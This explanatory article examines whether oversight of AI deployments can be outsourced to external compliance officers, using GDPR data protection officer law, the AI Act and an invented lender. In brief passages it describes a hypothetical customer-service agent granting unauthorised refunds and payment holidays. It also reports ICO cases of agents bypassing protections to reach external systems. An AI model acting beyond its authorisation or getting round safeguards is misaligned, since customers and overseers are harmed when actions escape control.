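# Can oversight of AI deployments be outsourced to external compliance officers?

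## External compliance officers and the oversight of AI

An external compliance officer works under a service contract and checks whether a client organisation follows the rules that apply to it. A familiar example in the European Union is the external data protection officer (DPO). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires many organisations to appoint a DPO and allows them to use an outside contractor. Firms that provide external DPOs have started to sell a similar service for artificial intelligence, called an "AI officer".

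Few mid-sized organisations have enough work for a full-time specialist, and an outsider with many clients may notice problems that staff have stopped seeing. But the outsider knows only what the client reveals and depends on the client for payment. AI officers are too new to have much of a public record, so the best available evidence on whether outsourcing works comes from data protection officers (DPOs). They have done a comparable job under the GDPR since 2018, though with legal protections that AI officers lack.

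The example throughout is an invented lender with 400 staff. It uses a credit-scoring model to assess loan applications, a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs, and an AI customer-service agent that answers borrowers and carries out simple requests. All figures for the lender are illustrative.

### What a data protection officer does

Under Article 39 of the GDPR, the DPO informs the organisation and its staff of their duties and advises on how to meet them. The DPO also monitors compliance with the law and with the organisation's own data protection policies, and advises on impact assessments, the written risk analyses that must precede risky uses of personal data. The DPO cooperates with the supervisory authority, the national regulator that enforces data protection law, and acts as its contact point. Customers and employees can approach the DPO too, so the organisation has to publish the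 DPO's contact details.

None of these tasks gives the DPO the power to make decisions. The controller, the GDPR's term for the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data, makes the decisions and is legally responsible for them. Appointing a DPO, whether an employee or a contractor, does not shift that responsibility.

Every public authority must have a DPO, except courts acting in their judicial capacity. A company must have one if its core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or consist of large-scale processing of sensitive data such as health records or criminal convictions. EU regulators' 2017 guidelines give credit scoring as an example of regular and systematic monitoring, so the lender almost certainly needs a DPO. Other organisations may appoint one voluntarily.

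The arrangement is widespread. According to a 2023 industry estimate, more than 700,000 organisations had registered data protection officers (DPOs). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's supervisory authorities, cites the estimate in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), its report on a large survey of DPOs and their organisations.

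Article 37(6) of the GDPR allows a data protection officer (DPO) to be a member of staff or to work under a service contract, on equal terms. A group of companies may also share one DPO if each company can easily reach that person. The EU chose a stricter rule for its own institutions. Their DPOs must be staff members unless the institution's size justifies a service contract and it does not share a DPO with another institution.

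Article 38 protects the DPO with six guarantees, which apply to employees and contractors alike:

- The organisation must involve the DPO, properly and in good time, in every issue that concerns personal data.
- It must provide the resources the DPO needs, including access to data and to the operations that use them.
- Nobody may instruct the DPO on how to carry out the tasks.
- The organisation may not dismiss or penalise the DPO for doing the job.
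- The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management.
- The DPO may take on other duties only if they create no conflict of interests.

The ban on dismissal is harder to apply to a contractor than to an employee, because a client that dislikes the advice can let the contract run out. Unlike companies under the GDPR, EU institutions need the consent of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), their data protection regulator, before they dismiss a DPO early. In January 2026 the EDPS adopted binding rules on how institutions must seek this consent.

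### Two meanings of oversight

In discussions of AI, "oversight" covers two different jobs, and a contract for one of them does not buy the other.

Human oversight is the supervision of a particular AI system in use, by people who can understand it, override it or stop it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the term this way. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or places it on the market) to design it so that people can supervise it. Article 26 requires the deployer (the organisation that uses it under its own authority) to assign that supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. At the lender, a loan officer performs human oversight when they see the credit score next to the application and can overrule it. So does the team leader who can switch off the customer-service agent when it starts promising refunds the lender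 does not offer.

Compliance oversight means advising on, monitoring and reporting on whether the organisation as a whole uses AI lawfully and in line with its own rules. A compliance officer would ask whether the lender has a complete list of its AI systems, whether loan officers ever overrule a score, and who has the authority to switch off the agent at a weekend. The DPO's statutory tasks are of this kind, so the DPO record is relevant to compliance oversight of AI.

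An outsider who works for the lender two days a month (again an illustration) cannot stop a faulty agent on the other days, but can find out whether anybody else could. A loan officer who carefully corrects individual scores sees only a few dozen files a week, and may never notice that the model marks down a whole group of applicants. If the lender hires an AI officer and then tells its regulator that human oversight is in place, it has confused reviewing the oversight arrangements with supervising the system day to day.

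### What an AI officer sells

*Outsourced AI Officer Services*, a sales page from the DPO Centre, describes one service on the market. The company offers a specialist for "one to several days per month" as an alternative to a full-time chief AI officer. The specialist writes policies and maps where the client uses AI. The service also covers lines of accountability, preparation for the AI Act, and risks such as bias, inaccuracy and misuse. The company, which also sells data protection officer services, advises clients not to give both roles to the same person because they need different expertise.

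The same page says that the AI Act does not mandate a specific job title, but that organisations may struggle to comply without a named individual in the role. The business making this claim hires out such individuals. The AI Act sets duties for deployers and lets them decide who carries them out. Some other EU laws do create compliance posts, including the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulate online platforms.

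The first of two consequences for a buyer is that an AI officer has none of the six guarantees in Article 38 unless the contract supplies them. The AI Act has no rules about the post, so none prevent an organisation from withholding information from its AI officer, dictating the officer's conclusions or ending the contract after an awkward report. If the management board refused a meeting, the lender's DPO could at least cite the GDPR, while an AI officer could cite only the contract.

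The duties of an external AI compliance officer are also unsettled. A DPO advises and monitors, and the law keeps the DPO out of decisions they would later have to review. The DPO Centre describes its AI lead as "responsible for how AI systems are governed" and offers advice on AI strategy in the same package, which is closer to management than to monitoring. Buying help to run an AI programme is reasonable, but a person who shapes the programme is badly placed to report on its failings. The buyer has to decide which of the two jobs the contract covers.

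### When the AI Act's duties begin

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages. Most of the duties that would occupy an AI officer concern high-risk systems and were to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Legislators attributed the postponement to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

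The duties for uses of AI that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU product safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review confirms that the earlier date covers employment and credit assessment, so it applies to the lender's CV-ranking tool and credit-scoring model. The postponement also covers the deployer's duty to assign human oversight. The customer-service agent would normally not be high-risk, as long as the lender does not let it assess applicants.

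Some older systems may be exempt for longer. If a type and model was lawfully on the market before the Act's cut-off date, further units can enter use without the new obligations until the design changes significantly. The lender should therefore find out when its supplier first put the scoring model on the market, and ask to be told of every redesign.

Two other amendments matter to an outside officer. The original Act required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI competently. Under the new Article 4, they must "take measures to support" its development but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. This duty covers all three of the lender's systems, but it gives an officer weaker grounds for demanding action than the old wording did. The new Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk systems use sensitive data,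 such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary, on conditions that include giving no "other parties" access to those data. On its face, that could bar an external officer from the records that would show whether the credit model discriminates, so a lender that plans such tests should take legal advice first.

Regardless of this, the GDPR already applies to the personal data that go into the scoring model and the CV-ranking tool, and the lender's DPO already has a duty to monitor both.

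### Reforms of the DPO rules

The rules for DPOs are changing, most visibly in Germany. German law goes further than the GDPR by requiring private organisations to appoint a DPO once 20 people there are constantly engaged in automated processing of personal data. Organisations of any size must also appoint one if their processing calls for an impact assessment, or if they commercially pass on personal data or conduct market research. According to de lege data's *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), a post on a German data protection law blog, the interior ministry's draft of 27 November 2026 would abolish all of these national duties from 1 January 2028. The ministry placed the change in a bill on administrative procedure and did not mention it in the official announcement. The bill is still an early draft, and parliament has not passed it.

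The draft follows a decision that the German chancellor and the heads of the federal states took on 4 December 2025. The association of German data protection officers opposes it, arguing that companies would keep every duty they now have, while the work would pass to managers who would then need to pay lawyers (BvD, 2025). The association's members earn their living from these appointments, but it is right that companies would keep their duties. De lege data makes the same point and predicts that many firms will wrongly conclude that having no DPO means having no data protection duties. If the lender were German, it would probably still need a DPO after 2028, because its credit scoring would meet the GDPR's own test. Smaller firms that didn't meet the test could appoint a DPO voluntarily, and Articles 37 to 39 would then apply to them in full.

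Dachwitz (2026), in *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen*, reported in July on the governing coalition's broader proposal to give small and medium-sized companies blanket exemptions from data protection rules. Supervisory authorities and civil society groups criticised the proposal. Germany cannot waive the GDPR by national statute, so exemptions from the GDPR itself would need a change in EU law.

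The wider Digital Omnibus, a separate EU proposal, would amend the GDPR. According to an account of the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting*, the board and the EDPS "strongly urge" legislators to reject the proposal's new definition of personal data. That definition could indirectly affect DPOs, because information that no longer counts as personal data would fall outside their remit. Organisations should check the final text for any change to Article 37 before relying on the current conditions for appointing a DPO.

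The 2017 guidelines on DPOs still appear to be the current EU guidance. The EDPB concluded from its survey that they needed further development, especially on conflicts of interest, and its *Work Programme 2026–2027* (2026) lists a "targeted update". No revised version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and de lege data still cited the 2017 text on 3 December. Spain's regulator, the AEPD (2026), published its own guidance on 19 November, covering the independence of DPOs, the organisational guarantees they need and conflicts of interest.

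### The 2023 survey and its biases

Much of the evidence on how DPOs fare comes from the EDPB's survey. During 2023, 25 supervisory authorities examined the position of DPOs, most of them using a common questionnaire. They contacted 61,962 recipients and received 17,490 completed replies (28 per cent), 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from DPOs. On average, 70 per cent of DPOs were on the staff of the organisation concerned. The remaining 30 per cent or so are the group closest to an outsourced AI officer, although some may work for a parent company or a sister authority. More than a third of the replies concerned a DPO shared by several organisations.

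The EDPB's EU figures are means of the national percentages unless it indicates otherwise, and for some questions it gives the median. One authority handled 10 replies and another 10,257, yet both count equally in the mean. The authorities also contacted different groups. Denmark's contacted municipalities, Austria's contacted financial firms, and Spain's contacted every DPO on its register. The questionnaire did not ask about the size of the organisation or the type of data it handled, so nobody can identify the answers of firms like the lender.

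A more serious problem is that organisations were reporting on their own compliance to a regulator. Phil Lee, a privacy consultant, told the IAPP, a professional association, that they had "an obvious incentive to present their compliance in the best possible light". The EDPB raises the same concern, and two of its results support it. Only 12 respondents admitted that they lacked a legally required DPO, and the EDPB considers it highly unlikely that this reflects the true extent of the problem. Respondents also reported better compliance in countries where the authority ran formal investigations than in those with large anonymous surveys. Differences between the organisations in each group could explain part of that gap, but it is also what one would expect if respondents were overstating their compliance to avoid a fine.

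DPOs who answered for themselves had their own reasons to distort their answers, for instance by overrating their skills or underrating their budgets. Only about one in eight of those contacted replied, and a DPO with many clients may have filled in the form once for all of them, which would leave external DPOs underrepresented. The EDPB called the results "encouraging" in its press release on *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). It is safer to read the favourable figures from organisations as upper limits. An organisation's admission of a failing to its regulator deserves more weight.

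### Access, independence and influence

The same three tests can show whether an outside DPO or AI officer provides real oversight. Each concerns what happens in practice, whatever the contract promises.

Access means that the officer learns what is going on in time to act on it. Suppose the lender's supplier delivers a new version of the credit-scoring model. The officer has access if the test results arrive before the new version goes live, with enough technical detail to question them, but not if the officer first hears of the change two months later from a rejected applicant's complaint. The duties in Article 38 to involve the DPO early and to provide resources are meant to secure this access.

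Independence means the officer is free to say what is wrong. The client can threaten that freedom through instructions or the prospect of a lost contract. A conflict of interest can also threaten it, for example if the officer chose a CV-ranking tool last year and must now assess whether it treats applicants fairly. The GDPR addresses these dangers by banning instructions to the officer, dismissal for doing the job and conflicts of interest.

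Influence means that the officer's work changes decisions. This is where the law helps least. A DPO has the right to report to top management, but management has no duty to follow the advice. If the officer recommends delaying the launch of the customer-service agent and the lender launches it on the planned day without giving a reason, the officer was heard but did not influence the decision. A high rate of accepted advice is weak evidence of influence on its own, since an officer who fears losing the contract may recommend only what the client already intends to do.

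## Deciding which oversight duties can be contracted out

An organisation that hires an outside AI officer keeps its legal duties, just as it does when it appoints a data protection officer. Under the GDPR, the controller must also be able to prove that it complies, whoever carries out the work. The AI Act places its duties on the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines the deployer as the body "using an AI system under its authority". An outside officer who reviews a lender's credit-scoring model is not using it, so the lender remains the deployer and owes every duty in Article 26.

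A contract with the officer cannot change this. Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, recognises contracts that reallocate obligations when a company puts its own name on another company's high-risk system. Article 26 has no such wording for deployers. The lender and its AI officer can agree who does the work, but the regulator will still send its questions to the lender.

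Outsourcing the underlying task can change who the deployer is. If the lender pays a recruitment agency to screen job applicants, and the agency ranks their CVs with its own software, the agency is probably the deployer of that software. The lender would normally still have duties under the GDPR for the applicants' data.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, took a similar position on AI agents on 8 October 2026. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance" (DIGIT, *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers*, 2026). The ICO had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and reached external systems (Stan, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*,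 2026). Hodge read the statement as a strong warning to companies that use AI as well as those that build it (*Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, 2026).

The statement does not bind EU regulators, and Nevinson was talking about software rather than contractors. But if a company cannot blame an agent it chose to deploy, it will struggle to blame an adviser who visits two days a month. It is less clear how far the agent's supplier shares the responsibility. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO also opened a call for evidence, which ran until 20 November, on who counts as the controller when an agent acts. The answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The code is unlikely to release a lender from responsibility for an agent it chose to let deal with its borrowers,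 whatever rules it sets for suppliers.

### Whether an outsider can provide human oversight

Article 26(2) requires the people assigned to human oversight to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, does not require these people to be employees, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

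The Act's rule on AI literacy also suggests that outsiders can do this work. It covers staff and other people who operate AI on the deployer's behalf, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that this summer's amendments kept both groups. A Q&A from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists contractors and service providers as examples of the second group. So the law leaves room for outside overseers, provided they meet the four requirements.

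An outsider can often meet the first two requirements, competence and training. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A specialist who has examined a dozen scoring models may do this better than a loan officer who has seen one. But the loan officer knows the customers, and may recognise that a seasonal worker's irregular income is less alarming than the score suggests. Training is mostly a practical matter, since a contractor can attend the supplier's course alongside the staff, but the lender will have to repeat it whenever the contractor sends somebody new.

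Authority is harder to contract out. A contractor can reverse an output or halt a system only with powers that the lender delegates, and these are of little use if the lender's staff don't know about them. If an outsider phones in the evening and tells a technician to disconnect the customer-service agent, the technician may reasonably refuse. The IAPP warns that companies tend to treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of human oversight. An outsider may not even appear on the chart. The lender would need a written delegation that names the system, the circumstances and the person who carries out the instruction, and should rehearse the procedure at least once.

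Support means time, tools and backing from managers when an intervention costs money. A loan officer who misses a monthly target after overruling the model needs that backing, and so does a contractor whose client can end the contract.

A contractor who has all four must also be present. A company that monitors the customer-service agent around the clock could therefore supply human oversight, but an AI officer who works two days a month could not.

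A human decision at the end of the process does not remove the need for oversight either. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* describes an example from the Commission's draft guidelines that is close to the lender's case. A tool that ranks job applications is still high-risk even if a manager approves the final hire.

Article 26(5) adds duties that begin when somebody notices a problem. If the lender has reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces these rules. After a serious incident, the lender must notify the provider immediately, and then the authority. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights,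 so a credit model that unlawfully gives lower scores to applicants of one ethnic origin could qualify.

An outside officer may well be the first to see such a pattern. Once the officer has put a warning in writing, the lender can hardly maintain that it had no reason for concern. But the officer cannot suspend the model, because the lender controls whether its loan officers use it. (Financial institutions that are subject to EU governance rules satisfy the Act's monitoring duty by following those rules, so the lender should check which regime covers it.)

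### How four EU laws treat outsiders

Where EU laws create a compliance post, their rules on who may fill it suggest what lawmakers thought outsiders could do.

The table below compares the GDPR and Regulation 2018/1725, which sets the stricter rule for the EU's own institutions, with two laws from other fields.

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to have a person within the organisation who is responsible for regulatory compliance. Under Article 15, this person must ensure that the company checks its devices before release, keeps technical documents up to date and reports safety problems. Micro and small enterprises, which have fewer than 50 staff, may use an outsider but must have that person "permanently and continuously at their disposal".

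Article 41 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to set up a compliance function that is independent of their operations. Its head must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body and can be removed only with that body's approval. The Act does not expressly bar contractors from the more junior compliance posts. It also requires an annual audit by an independent outside organisation.

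| Law and post | Who may hold it | Main work | Apparent view of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 37: data protection officer | An employee or a contractor | Advising and monitoring | Suitable for organisations of any size |
| Regulation 2018/1725, Article 43: DPO of an EU institution | An employee; a contractor only if the institution's size justifies it and it shares no DPO | Advising and monitoring | A fallback for small bodies |
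| Medical Device Regulation, Article 15: person responsible for regulatory compliance | Somebody within the organisation; small firms may use an outsider | Ensuring checks before release, documentation and safety reports | Acceptable for small firms if always available |
| Digital Services Act, Article 41: head of compliance | An independent senior manager | Monitoring, advising and ensuring that the company deals with its risks | Better suited to auditing than to running compliance |

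Lawmakers seem to have been comfortable with outsiders who advise and monitor, but less so when the post involves daily operations or the organisation can afford an employee. The two data protection laws provide the most useful comparison because the job hardly differs between them. If lawmakers had thought contractors did it equally well, they would have had little reason to prefer staff in their own institutions. The GDPR's equal treatment of staff and contractors may therefore owe more to the needs of small companies than to confidence in outsiders.

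This is an inference from the rules. Cost and sector tradition may explain some of the differences, and a preference in a statute is not evidence of how well outsiders perform. Still, the comparison is somewhat discouraging for a firm with 400 staff. It would be far too large for the small-firm exception in the medical device rules, and an AI officer who had to approve each new version of a model would be doing work similar to the pre-release checks that those rules normally keep in-house.

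### Lessons from internal audit

Internal auditors check whether an organisation's governance, risk management and controls work, and report directly to its board. Companies already staff this function in different ways. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three of them for the companies that develop the most advanced AI models:

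- In-house: employees do the work under a chief audit executive.
- Co-sourced: the internal function keeps control of the audit plan, the methods and the reporting line, and brings in outside specialists for particular audits.
- Outsourced: an outside firm supplies most or all of the auditors, and the company keeps only a liaison or coordinating role.

They rate the risks of each model in four areas, so a low rating is good.

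| Area of risk | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence and credibility | Medium | Low | Low |
| Expertise | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Information security and data protection | Low | Medium | High |
| Cost, rigidity and scalability | Medium | Low | Medium |

In-house auditors understand the systems and can follow up their findings over time, but outsiders may suspect them of being too lenient on their own company. An outside firm brings established methods and comparisons with other clients, but its audit loses much of its value if the company refuses to share sensitive information. Co-sourcing, in which in-house and outside auditors share the work, does best overall. Its main drawback is the need for coordination, because the two teams can duplicate work or leave it unclear who must act on a finding.

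These ratings are the researchers' judgements, supported by professional standards and examples rather than by data on audit outcomes. The most doubtful rating is the low independence risk for outsourced audit. Gomez and colleagues emphasise how independent the auditors appear to others, but also warn of conflicts of interest where the audit firm sells consultancy or tools. A contractor that looks independent to a regulator can still soften a report to keep the client.

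Bringing in an outside reviewer does not guarantee access either. Gomez and colleagues describe a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the underlying sensitive evidence. This protected the company's secrets but left METR dependent on what the company chose to disclose.

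Monzo, a British digital bank, has used all three models, moving from fully outsourced internal audit to co-sourcing and then to a largely in-house team between 2018 and 2024. Gomez and colleagues cite this as evidence that a company can set up outsourced audit quickly and change it later. A growing bank might build its own team simply because it now has enough work for one, so the move does not show that outsourcing failed at Monzo. The lender could also use outsourcing as a first stage, provided it learns enough from the arrangement to take the work over.

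A lender that only uses AI differs from a frontier developer in ways that affect the ratings. A developer has model files that a thief could misuse on a large scale, so giving outsiders access is dangerous. The lender has personal data and commercial secrets, but confidentiality terms and restricted accounts can deal with most of that risk. The lender also has more to gain from outside expertise. Gomez and colleagues worry that audit firms may know less about the technology than a developer's own staff, but an outside specialist would probably know more than anyone at the lender. However, the lender's suppliers hold much of the technical information, and hiring an officer does not by itself give the lender a right to see it.

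The warning about knowledge of the organisation applies to both kinds of company. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a control works in practice or only on paper. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented its risks and incident procedures but left known software weaknesses unpatched. An AI officer who spends two days a month reading policies could miss the same kind of failure.

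The jobs also differ, because an internal auditor usually examines arrangements that other people have made, while a compliance officer advises as those arrangements take shape. The ratings are therefore a better guide to the AI officer's reviews than to the officer's advice. The arrangement preferred in the study, an internal executive who can call on outside specialists, is easier to apply to AI oversight. A company as small as the lender may not need a full-time executive, but it needs one employee who knows the systems, gives the officer information and follows up on the findings.

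### Sorting the lender's duties

The lender buys all three of its AI systems from suppliers. Suppose it has a compliance team of three, a small IT department and no machine learning specialist. It plans to hire an external AI officer for two days a month.

For each duty, the lender can ask whether the work ends in advice an employee can understand and act on, whether it depends on facts only insiders have, and whether it commits the lender or cannot wait for the officer's next visit. Some duties fall under more than one heading. The AI Act does not prescribe how to divide the work, so the lists below reflect a judgement about how the lender should do it.

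The lender can outsource these duties:

- Following changes in the law and explaining what they mean for each system.
- Training loan officers and recruiters to recognise the limits of scores and rankings.
- Reviewing a sample of past decisions, for example to see how often loan officers overrule the credit model and whether they give reasons.
- Testing whether the procedures for overriding and stopping a system work.

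It should share these:

- Keeping the list of AI systems. Staff report what they use, and the officer compares their answers with invoices and software licences.
- Classifying each system. The officer writes the legal analysis and the lender approves it. The IAPP points out that "It is just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis.
- Assessing the credit model's impact on fundamental rights.
- Monitoring performance. The IT department keeps the logs for high-risk systems, for at least six months where the lender controls them, and the officer looks for patterns.
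- Investigating incidents. The officer can advise whether an incident is serious, but the lender must report it on time even if the officer is away.

These must stay inside:

- Approving a deployment, a major update or a new purpose for an existing system.
- Supervising individual decisions, including the power to overrule a score.
- Stopping a system in real time, and deciding when it may restart.
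- Accepting or rejecting the officer's advice, and answering to regulators for the result.

The lender and the compliance officer can share the work of a fundamental rights assessment, for example. Article 27, as reproduced by Eduverse, requires certain deployers, including those that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, to carry out this assessment before first use. It covers how and how often the lender will use the model, which groups it may affect, what harm it may cause, who will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. The compliance officer can identify likely harms and draft the text, but only the lending department can say how loan officers will use the score, and management has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The lender must then notify the authority of the results. The CV-ranking tool would not normally need this assessment, because the lender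 is a private employer.

Approval has to stay in-house because it commits the lender to a risk that its customers will bear and that it will have to answer for. An officer who approves a launch also cannot credibly review it afterward. Even a small product decision can change the lender's legal duties. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. If a manager has the customer-service agent start assessing loan applicants, the lender could therefore take on a provider's much heavier duties, including a formal conformity assessment. The officer should warn management of this before the change, but the decision belongs to management.

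The lender has to keep the ability to stop a system in-house, mainly because of time. Suppose the customer-service agent starts offering unauthorised payment holidays at ten o'clock on a Friday evening, and handles ten conversations an hour. If an employee on call can switch it off within 30 minutes, about five borrowers are affected. If nobody does so until nine on Monday morning, about 590 are. The lender could also pay an outside monitoring company to raise the alarm, or even to switch the agent off under agreed conditions. It would still need an employee who can switch the agent off without the contractor, in case the alarm fails or the contract ends.

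The internal list also sets the minimum knowledge the lender has to keep. Futurium's *Outsourcing Arrangements* (2024), a post on a European Commission discussion platform and not official guidance, warns that outsourcing must not turn an organisation into an "empty shell" that cannot operate independently. If nobody at the lender can explain what the credit score measures, management cannot judge the officer's advice, and its approval of a new model is a formality. At least one employee should know each system well enough to question the officer's conclusions and to take over if the officer leaves.

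## Checking a provider for conflicts of interest

Many firms that offer AI oversight also sell legal advice, software or help with buying AI systems, so the provider the lender chooses may end up reviewing its own work or a product it earns money from. Buyers can learn what to look for from court and regulatory decisions under the GDPR's conflict-of-interest rule for data protection officers.

### The X-FAB Dresden test

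The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2023 judgment in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC*. FC worked for X-FAB, a German company, and chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. In 2015 X-FAB and several related companies each made him their data protection officer (DPO). They dismissed him from that post in December 2017 at the request of the regional data protection authority. FC sued to keep the post, and X-FAB argued that nobody could properly hold both positions.

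The court held that a DPO's other duties must not impair the DPO's work. In particular, a DPO may not have tasks that involve "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the DPO must review those choices independently. The GDPR calls these objectives and methods the purposes and means of processing. At the lender, the purpose might be to predict which applicants will default. The means would include the choice of model, its input data and how long the lender keeps the results.

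National courts have to apply this test case by case, looking at how the organisation works and what its own policies say. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether chairing a works council fails the test. It said that national laws against dismissing DPOs must not keep a DPO in post who has lost their independence through a conflict of interest. A provider therefore cannot use those laws to keep an appointment that it should have declined because of a conflict.

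A DPO can have a conflict of interest without deciding how data is processed. A lawyer who defends the lender in court, for example, would struggle to give an impartial view of the practice in dispute. The court's wider statement that other duties must not impair the DPO's work covers this situation. CMS's *Data Protection Officers Avoiding a Conflict of Interest* reports the UK regulator's guidance that a DPO should not have to manage competing objectives that could put data protection second to business interests. This more commercial wording is the most useful for judging an outside firm, whose conflicts usually come from what else it sells.

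Many organisations fail even the narrow version of the test. In the EDPB survey, about a fifth of respondents said that their DPO had a role in decisions on processing, and about a fifth said that the DPO was responsible for the lawfulness of processing. Around 45 per cent had their DPO draft or negotiate contracts. The Belgian figures in the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF DPO* are similar for decisions on processing (18.7 per cent) and higher for contracts (about 62 per cent). The figures do not separate DPOs who are employees from those who are contractors.

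### Conflicts that regulators have found in external DPOs

Paal and Cornelius (2022), writing in a German data protection journal, note that many companies appoint lawyers as external DPOs, and that a lawyer's suitability depends on their other work for the client as well as on skill. One authority in the EDPB survey found that companies sometimes asked the law firm serving as their DPO to represent them in court in data protection cases. A lawyer in that position might have to defend a practice they had earlier warned the client about.

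Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has asked all public bodies to choose a DPO who does not defend them in court at all. Its guidance for public bodies, *Documento di indirizzo su designazione, posizione e compiti del responsabile*, discusses a municipality whose DPO was also its defence lawyer in a case brought by a resident. The municipality saw no conflict because the case was not about data protection. The Garante disagreed because it is hard to predict which issues a lawsuit will raise, and because a resident with a complaint is unlikely to trust a DPO who is also the town's advocate.

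The EU's own institutions face a similar rule. According to the EDPS's *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025), a DPO must not represent the institution before the EU courts in any data protection case, even if the DPO had no earlier involvement in it.

A second kind of conflict arises when one DPO serves both a controller and its processor, the company that handles personal data on the controller's behalf. The EDPB describes a case involving an external DPO. The controller has to monitor the processor, so the DPO was working for both the monitor and the company being monitored. Suppose the supplier of the lender's customer-service agent loses a batch of borrowers' conversations. One person cannot serve both companies well, because the lender's DPO should press for a full account while the supplier's DPO may be advising on how much the supplier has to disclose.

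When two institutions share a DPO and one wants to send personal data to the other, the EDPS allows an assistant or the DPO of a third institution to assess the transfer instead. This works for an occasional decision, but the lender has to monitor its supplier all year, so a substitute would do much of the officer's job.

The Garante also found "numerous" public bodies whose IT supplier provided their DPO. In some, the same people gave technical support and worked on the DPO service. These people could not judge impartially whether the supplier was reliable or its security adequate, and after a data breach they would have had to assess their own employer's conduct. Some bodies lacked the contract that the GDPR requires between a controller and a processor, an omission that an independent DPO would have pointed out. The Garante considered the conflict even more striking where the supplier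 had also sold the client its own software.

A consortium that already provided services to its member bodies offered to act as their DPO for free. The Garante objected to the conflict of interest more than to the price. For AI buyers too, it is a warning sign when a company that sells them something else offers a free or very cheap officer, since the company may hope to recover the cost through its other sales.

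The Garante prefers that public bodies not appoint a supplier as their DPO. If a public body sees no alternative, the DPO must not hold a senior position in the supplier's business, and the supplier must strictly separate its DPO work from its other services. The public body must also document its reasons, because these measures do not remove the risk entirely.

A further conflict affects companies based outside the EU, many of which must appoint a representative in the EU to deal with regulators and the public. In its 2019 guidelines on the GDPR's territorial scope, the EDPB treats this role as incompatible with that of an external DPO, because a representative acts on the company's instructions and a DPO may not accept any. The lender is an EU company, so it needs no representative. However, the AI Act requires non-EU providers of high-risk systems to appoint an authorised representative,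 and a bidder might hold that post for the supplier of the lender's credit-scoring model. The bidder would then deal with regulators for the supplier while checking the supplier's model for the lender.

### The Berlin fine

In September 2022, Berlin's data protection authority fined a subsidiary of an e-commerce group €525,000. The subsidiary's data protection officer was also the managing director of two service companies in the same group, which provided customer service and carried out orders for the subsidiary. He was therefore monitoring companies he ran himself, according to the authority's press release, *Conflict of interest of company data protection officer* (BlnBDI, 2022).

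Suppose a customer complains that one of the service companies has kept her data for too long. The DPO would have to investigate a practice that he approved, or at least tolerated, as managing director, and then advise the subsidiary whether to take action against his own company.

The authority had warned the subsidiary in 2021. When it checked again in 2022, the same person was still DPO, and it treated the delay of almost a year as intentional. It also considered the group's turnover of hundreds of millions of euros and the large number of customers and employees who relied on the DPO. It reduced the fine because the subsidiary cooperated and ended the conflict during the proceedings. DataGuidance puts the authority's fines for the year at €716,575, so this fine was nearly three-quarters of the total. The fine was not final when the authority announced it, and no later court ruling seems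 to be public.

This DPO came from another company in the same group as the fined company, so the case resembles the use of an outside provider more closely than most cases do. If an independent firm supplied both the lender's customer-service agent and its AI officer, the officer would be in much the same position. The case also suggests that a client should act quickly once it learns of a conflict, because ignoring the warning increased the fine.

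### Why the published cases involve insiders

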